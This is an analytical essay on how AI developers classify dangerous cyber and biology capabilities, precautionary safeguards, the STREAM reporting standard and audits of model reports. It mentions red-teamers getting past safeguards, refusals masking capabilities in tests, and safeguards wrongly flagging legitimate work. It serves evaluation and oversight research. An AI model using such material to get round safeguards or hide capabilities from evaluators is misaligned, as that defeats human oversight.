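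OpenAI's thresholds list alternative conditions, and meeting either one is enough. Anyone who claims that a model is below Critical therefore has to show that it meets neither.

The first condition for Critical depends on how many systems a model can break into, not how many methods it knows, so one technique that opened many well-defended systems could meet it. When OpenAI named Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, it described the model's abilities in terms close to this condition. In the expert tests included in that announcement, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Two systems are hardly "many", so the conclusion must rest partly on other evidence or on an inference from these hard cases. That inference seems reasonable, but two examples alone can't establish that Astra could break into many systems.

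#### Mythos 5 and the meaning of CB-2

Anthropic classified Mythos 5 as CB-1 with little hesitation. It wrote that the model's strong results in expert tests, and its strength compared with earlier models, would put it in that class "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

CB-2 was much harder to judge. The best evidence that Mythos 5 had reached it came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each working with an expert on language models, designed a way to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams, and in 16 hours they produced work that graders thought would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. But reviewers found that the model rarely had original ideas and misjudged how errors would build up over a long project.

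Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not meet the definition, although it thought the model might already replace world-class experts "in a few areas". One area can be enough, just as one method can, because a team that lacks only one kind of expert needs a substitute only for that kind. Anthropic's decision was right if the few areas exclude the expertise that currently holds such teams back. Otherwise, the model would seem to meet the definition, even if it does poorly elsewhere.

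The threshold's earlier wording might have given a different result. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that Anthropic changed the threshold from significantly helping threat actors to replacing scarce experts, which is strictly harder to reach. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. The objection seems logically right, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing anyone on it. Mythos 5 may be an example. Anthropic thinks that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds much like the old threshold. But the decision affected the safeguards less than one might expect, because Anthropic added its new biology filters to Fable 5 anyway.

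Anthropic's test with two levels of concern measures whether a model's designs for ten targets would get past the screening that suppliers use. The low level requires success with all ten targets, each on at least one screening method. The high level requires getting past every screening method, but with only one target. A model could therefore reach the high level with one target and still miss the low level because it failed with the other nine. Mythos 5 had some success with two of the ten, which put it below the low level, although a person who wants to cause harm needs only one target.

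#### Later decisions

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 in July 2026. In September it put Claude Opus 5.5 in CB-1 but not CB-2, explaining that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. Even so, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.

Two smaller models followed, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. Anthropic treated both as CB-1 and concluded that neither reached CB-2, largely because more capable models hadn't. It ran only automated tests in this area on Haiku 5.5. In one part of one test, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of genetic sequences better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It was poor at using those predictions to design anything, so the conclusion is probably still right. But a comparison of overall capability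 can miss a particular step like this one, where a weaker model does better.

In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi accepts this kind of inference from a stronger model to a similar one, provided that the second model's lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. They might change it, because a user who can afford more attempts is more likely to see a method that the model rarely gives.

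### Acting before the evidence is in

Developers made several of these decisions before they were sure that a model had the dangerous capability. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help to require its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with them. OpenAI strengthened its biology safeguards in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High threshold. It later planned for High cyber capabilities in the same way, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

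As the evidence changed, OpenAI went in less than a month from being unable to rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold to saying that it did. The definition of Critical stayed the same throughout. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), from 7 August, says that when the company could not rule out Critical, it restricted network and tool access, monitored the model for risky actions, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, mentions "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold, and two weeks later OpenAI said that it did.

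This sequence illustrates the case for precautionary triggers. If OpenAI had waited until it was confident, people would have worked on a Critical model for more than three weeks under weaker security. Proving that a model can't do something is hard, and so is setting precise thresholds. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, recalls that a team he worked with at Anthropic tried to combine levels of hacking, planning and social engineering into thresholds, but couldn't defend them. A developer that waits for a precise threshold and conclusive evidence may not act until after the harm has happened.

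We can express the case as a rule. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, L the expected loss if it does and the developer adds no safeguards, r the share of that loss the safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. Adding them is worthwhile when

p > C / (rL).

If the loss would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it, they are worth adding when the probability that the model has the capability is above 2 per cent. A developer could easily be right to act on a capability that the model probably doesn't have.

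If someone imagines a large enough loss, the rule will also justify almost any safeguard at almost any p, even on a model that has shown no sign of the capability. CSIS wants evaluators to measure how much closer a skill brings a particular person to a particular harm. Gekker and colleagues worry about tests that are too strict as well as tests that miss a danger, because strict tests can lead to needless restrictions, and people may stop trusting the evaluations by the time a real risk appears. They therefore want experts to agree on thresholds before testing.

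Precautions burden defenders as well as the developer. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might wrongly flag and interrupt legitimate activity, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. CSIS, which supports safeguards, also argues that defenders need early access to models that are good at hacking. If they can't get it, C, the cost of precaution, is larger than the developer's own expenses.

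On balance, the precautionary approach seems right for measures that developers can take quickly and later undo, such as restricting access during tests. Developers can loosen safeguards, as Anthropic did when it cut Fable 5's biology blocks. The case for a lasting restriction is weaker when the only reason for it is that nobody has ruled out the capability, because that is true of many capabilities in many models.

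Precaution can also make a threshold less informative. By October 2026 Anthropic was applying CB-1 to models ranging from Mythos 5.1 to Haiku 5.5, a small model built for routine work. The threshold still triggers safeguards, but it no longer helps tell these models apart. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the narrower safeguards that Anthropic used for Opus 5, while Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 have broader ones that also limit some biology research. thezvi asks why Fable 5 should need stricter biology filters than Opus 5, given how similar their abilities seem. Both models are under CB-1 and Anthropic judged that both fall below CB-2, so neither threshold explains the difference.

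## What a report must state about completeness

When one capability threshold covers both a developer's strongest model and a small one built for routine work, readers have to learn what each model can do from the rest of the model report. For task T, the most useful facts would be which methods the evaluators looked for, which they found and which they never tried, but the most detailed standard for such reports does not require any of these facts.

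### What STREAM requires

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed the "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports" (STREAM) after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard's first version has 28 criteria in six groups and is meant for chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are question sets that work like exams.

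| Group | Criteria | What the model report has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and limits on time or tokens |
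| Model performance | 3 | Scores with their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time available for review, and any disagreements |

(Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so a single test rarely has to meet all 28.)

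For each criterion, a test earns one point, half a point or nothing. Half a point requires everything in a stated minimum, and a full point also requires most of a longer list. All the information has to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

A report's threat model must at least state the type of person, the kind of misuse and the AI capabilities involved. To get full marks, the report must also give a reason to think the test measures the right capability, and note any major limitations.

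Developers must also state what they would conclude from different scores. In a hypothetical example from the STREAM standard, human novices score 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The evaluators think this test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so they treat a model's score below 60 as strong evidence that it lacks expert-level skill. They treat a score of 60 or more as only minor evidence that it has the skill, and would then run further tests. A low score on this test is therefore more informative than a high one, which a reader could not tell from the score alone. STREAM also requires developers to state whether they chose such cut-offs before or after running the test.

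This kind of cut-off works better for a single skill than for a task with several methods, because a low average across methods can hide one that the model knows completely.

Developers must report scores with an uncertainty range and the number of runs. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3 per cent over ten runs, with a 95 per cent interval from 42.1 to 52.5, and reaches 68.8 per cent in its best run. Evaluators who applied the 60 per cent cut-off to the average would rule the skill out, but if they applied it to the best run they would have to keep testing. McCaslin and colleagues think that the best run may deserve extra weight when the capability is dangerous, because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. A developer that sets a cut-off should therefore name the statistic it applies to. The number of runs also matters because the best of ten runs will usually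 be higher than the best of three.

The elicitation criteria concern how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's capabilities. Developers must list the safeguards that were active, say whether anyone tried to get around them, and describe the prompts, tools and attempts. Where refusals affected the results, they should say how much. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the model lacks a capability or refused to show it.

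Finally, developers must say what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they put this on record before testing. The standard's example is a rule that raises a model's risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions:

- It beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers get past its safeguards at least 40 per cent of the time.
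- Internal tests show a major increase in threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel wants stronger safeguards.

Outsiders could easily check whether a developer had followed this rule, but the rule does not suit the one-method reading. A model that raised novices' success by 60 points and beat the experts on every benchmark would meet only two conditions, so it would stay at the lower level. The claim that a model does not know how to do T does not need such a rule, because one confirmed method would disprove it.

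### The missing criterion

None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers which methods the evaluators tested and which they left out. Suppose the evaluators of task T followed STREAM fully. They would describe the threat model, print the prompt, list the safeguards and report that the model gave a complete working method in 85.5 per cent of 200 attempts, with a 95 per cent interval from about 80 to 90. They could meet every criterion without mentioning that T has five known methods, or that two of them never appeared.

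The sample answer could even mislead people. A representative sample would almost certainly describe method B, and an engineer who saw only that answer might block only method B.

Some of the criteria partly address completeness. The threat model has to include the kind of misuse, such as whether it involves known or novel agents, but each kind may include many methods. Evaluators who use only some of a test's questions must explain how they chose them, but that explanation doesn't cover what the test's writers left out. The note on major limitations is the most promising place for information about coverage. In the troubleshooting example, the imagined evaluators volunteer that about 30 per cent of the questions concern a narrow set of techniques that most misuse would not involve. But developers need to include such a note only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues concede that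 outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has ignored such a requirement.

They do discuss the choice of methods in an appendix on human trials. People can often do a laboratory task in several ways, but researchers may be able to provide the equipment for only one. If the participants fail, the result is evidence about that method but tells readers little about the others. Planning a task on paper leaves participants free to choose any method, but many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought such exercises were highly dubious substitutes for the real activity. Evaluators who want to cover many methods may therefore have to accept a less reliable test.

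The gap in STREAM, the main standard, is understandable because benchmark questions rarely belong to one method. The same troubleshooting skill, for example, may be useful in several. But the gap becomes a problem when a developer uses a benchmark score to conclude that a model can or cannot do a task. It would help to add a criterion to the last group requiring the developer to state, for each such conclusion, how many methods the evaluators considered, how they compiled the list and decided what counted as a separate method, how many they tested, and why they left out the rest. McCaslin and colleagues describe STREAM as a first version and invite others to improve it.

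Even with this addition, STREAM would grade only the reporting. STREAM warns that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as outsiders have enough information to notice, and that nobody should use the grades to judge whether a model is safe. A developer that had tested only B and said so plainly would deserve full marks on the new criterion but would still know nothing about E.

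### What auditors found

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting independently before all three discussed the grades. They then sent the results to the companies for comment. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. The developers published their reports before STREAM existed, so a low grade shows that a report lacked information but doesn't show that its developer broke a promise to include it.

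Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were fully or partly met in at least one of the three reports, eight of them fully. No single test came close to these combined totals.

| Model report | Criteria at least partly met for a single test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 |

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. These included full details of elicitation and the conditions that would have falsified the conclusion, both of which readers need to judge an inability claim.

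One of their examples shows how much the format of a test can matter. OpenAI had used a version of SecureBio's virology questions in which the model picks one answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio later tested them on its harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores would have thought that o3 was no better at virology. (SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have known about it from that publication.)

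The choice of comparison can also affect what readers conclude. DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. On one test, the experts had answered questions in a harder format than the model had, so that comparison favors the model.

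Reed and colleagues warn that three reports from one season may not represent later practice, and it seemed to them that reports were becoming more detailed. No one seems to have published a similar grading of the 2026 reports. STREAM would give no extra credit for some of the detail in them, such as Anthropic's separate levels of concern for success "on at least one method" and "on all methods".

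In June 2025, critics had made a more basic complaint about the same three models, which was that developers who published strong scores often did not explain why those scores were compatible with safety. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. But o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests of knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI reported, and OpenAI did not say which result would have shown that the model could give such help. DeepMind concluded that Gemini did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key stages. Those words refer to reliability and depth respectively, but the only results DeepMind shared came from six multiple-choice tests, which are poor evidence about whether a model can supply a whole method.

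The critics also thought that developers were underestimating their models. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Either figure could be right for some purpose, but a reader who didn't know how many attempts each allowed could draw opposite conclusions from them.

One reply was that very high thresholds were reasonable because a model could do very well on the tests of the time and still be of limited use in practice. The tests did not require a model to remember a long project or keep learning as it went. This may explain why an expert-level score need not mean danger, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that reasoned this way could have said so in a sentence or two.

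When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, it restricted the model's strongest cyber capabilities. This makes it harder to maintain the more pessimistic view that better explanations would hardly matter because test results seldom affect what companies do, though that doubt was reasonable in 2025.

### Claims about "AI" in research papers

Officials and journalists also learn what AI can do from academic papers, many of which have a similar problem. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for language-model papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 that evaluated a model. To measure how far behind the tested models were, they used an index from the research organization Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score.

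Among the 12,668 papers that could be placed on this scale, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time. That gap is about 1.3 times the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

These figures for the gap are uncertain because only 18.4 per cent of the full-text papers gave the date of testing, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for most of the others. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully, so this smaller figure may not be typical either.

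Their findings about wording don't depend on those dates. They estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2 per cent of full texts and 2.2 per cent of abstracts disclosed whether it was on. The effects of such settings can compound. If nine settings each reduced performance by 5 per cent, and the effects were independent, the model would keep about 63 per cent of its full performance, or about 39 per cent if each reduced it by 10 per cent. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that real settings interact, so these figures are only illustrations.

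They did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't say how many of the conclusions were wrong. They also studied fields such as medicine, law and education, not tests for dangerous capabilities. Still, the habit they describe is especially risky for claims that AI can't do something. If an old model without tools can do T, a newer one with tools probably can too, but if the old model fails, we learn very little about the newer one. A careless summary is therefore more likely to be false if it reads "AI cannot do T" than if it reads "AI can do T."

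To fix this, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist of what authors should disclose. But a checklist at the back of a paper or model report won't help people who read only the abstract. The sentence people will quote should include the model's version, its settings and the word "one" in "at least one method".

### What official guidance adds

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* comes closest of any official guidance to requiring a statement about completeness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, published it in July 2026. The guidance advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, to specify what the test covers and to "acknowledge any excluded aspects". For task T, evaluators could follow this advice by writing that they did not ask the model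 for methods C and E.

Under the guidance, evaluators should also measure the components of a capability separately and choose statistics that suit their purpose, such as worst-case statistics for assessing risk. The worst case for a defender is the method that the model gives most reliably, so the average over T's methods would be the wrong figure to lead with.

Evaluators often adjust their prompts until the model does better. The network advises them to do this on one set of questions and report the results from another, because the prompts may otherwise fit the particular questions too closely and inflate the score. But a complete method for T proves the one-method claim even if it appeared while the evaluators were still adjusting their prompts. If they reported only the final run, they could truthfully write "no successes" about a model they had watched succeed. They should therefore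 report the final score and, separately, any complete method they saw along the way.

The network's guidance covers only automated tests. It doesn't cover red-teaming, agent tasks or human trials, which provide much of the best evidence about dangerous capabilities. It also doesn't cover the interpretation of results, the stage at which evaluators use a score to claim that a model knows how to do something.

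It builds on AI 800-2, a US draft of voluntary guidance that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced in January 2026. The draft has a section on analyzing and reporting results. NIST took comments until the end of March, but the network's July document still links to the draft, and no final version seems to have appeared by October. In its guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the context of use it is meant to inform. For T, the engineer would then know whether the evaluators had set out to find one method or all of them.

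The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter in one respect. According to the network, an appendix to the code requires developers to show that their evaluations are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. External validity means that a test's results also hold in the real world. A developer that had tested only method B could hardly show that its finding that users can't do T with the model's help is externally valid, because real users are free to try other methods. A regulator could therefore reasonably interpret the requirement as covering which methods the evaluators tested.

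### When the full list is too dangerous to publish

Developers sometimes have a good reason to leave methods out of a public report. A complete list would help an attacker. A table showing that the model readily gives B, and gives C to anyone who asks for an alternative, would also show the attacker what to request. Methods the model doesn't know may be just as sensitive, because they work and the developer may have built no filter against them.

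Replacing the names with letters removes much of this danger, and publishing only totals removes more. A total such as "three of the five methods on our list" doesn't identify any method, although an attacker can still learn from it that it may be worth asking again after a refusal. The totals are probably enough for an official to decide whether to worry about the model, but the engineer needs the names to design filters.

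Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, a developer can leave hazardous details out of its report without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. The standard indicates where this is likely to be necessary, but developers can also do it elsewhere if they reasonably believe that publication would be against the public interest.

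This arrangement is weak because readers have to trust a statement about evidence they can't see, and such statements can mean very different things. McCaslin and colleagues require an attestation "relevant to this information", which could be either "we received the list of methods" or "we searched for missing methods and found none". The developer also decides what is too dangerous to publish, and it may be tempted to withhold results that are merely embarrassing.

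The outside body may also be in a weak position. If it depends on the developer for access to future models, it may be reluctant to publish its doubts. It may have only a few days, or it may consult the same specialists as the developer and overlook the same methods. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, as a reason for more transparency about AI. The case also suggests that an outside body should run some tests of its own, because a company can mislead people who see only the results it gives them. Each additional organization that holds the list also increases the risk that it leaks.

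An attestation would be worth more if it had to answer a fixed set of questions:

- Did the outside body see every method on the list and the results for each?
- Did it compile its own list first, and how many methods did this add?
- Did it repeat any tests or grade any answers again?
- How long did it have, and who paid for the work?
- Could it publish a disagreement without the developer's permission?

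The answers would be short, and none would help anyone do T. They would let readers distinguish a real check from a mere record that one took place, though they wouldn't prove that the list was complete.

### Better ways to say it

A report could replace "The model knows how to do T" with one of three statements, depending on what the evaluators have found. The proposed wording below draws on STREAM, on the network's advice about scope, and on the difference between the one-method and all-methods readings, but no existing standard prescribes it.

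The weakest statement needs only the original 200 attempts:

> With its safeguards off, this version of the model gave a complete working method for T in 171 of 200 attempts. Specialists judged the answers on paper. We did not test how many other methods it knows.

This is enough for the official, who wants to know whether to worry about the model. In a headline, it could become "the model knows at least one way to do T", which is only slightly longer than the original sentence and which the engineer is much less likely to misunderstand.

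For the second statement, suppose the evaluators also ask for each of the five methods by name, 40 times each:

> We asked for each of the five methods on our specialists' list. The model gave three of them in full, in 40, 34 and 29 out of 40 attempts respectively. It never gave the other two in full, but its answers for one of them usually lacked only one step. We did not test methods outside the list.

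The engineer now knows that blocking one method won't be enough. She can get the names from the developer or the outside body. One of the two remaining methods may need a safeguard too, because a user might be able to fill the gap. She also knows from the last sentence that a sixth method could exist.

The third statement is about all the methods, including any that the specialists missed:

> We estimate that the model can state at least three of about five methods for T. Two panels of specialists, working separately, each listed four methods, and three were on both lists. Our estimate of the total assumes that the panels did not tend to overlook the same methods. We counted procedures that differed only in interchangeable materials as one method.

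This statement is the most useful for planning defenses as a whole, but also the easiest to get wrong, because the total depends on the counting rule and on whether the panels are independent. Evaluators who can't justify both the rule and the assumption of independence should make only the first two statements.

The evaluators can't claim that the model does not know how to do T, because it gives B nearly every time. They could make an inability claim about method E, but 40 failed requests are too few. The true rate of success could still be about 7 per cent, and at that rate someone who asked five times would have about a 30 per cent chance of getting E. Suppose they make 400 requests instead, and all of them fail. They could then write:

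> We asked the model for method E by name 400 times, with varied wording, and it never gave the method in full. We used a version without refusals, but we gave it no tools and no extra training. If other requests resemble ours, fewer than about 0.75 per cent should succeed (95 per cent confidence). We therefore think a novice who asks this version a few times is unlikely to get E. We make no claim about people who can train the model, tools that appear later or other methods for T. We will withdraw our conclusion if requests like ours succeed more often than we estimated.

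The claim specifies the user, the elicitation and the evidence that would overturn it. It is deliberately weaker than "the model does not know E".

A claim about a whole task would need results like these for every method. With five methods, that would mean grading 2,000 answers, not counting any from tests in which the model had tools or further training.
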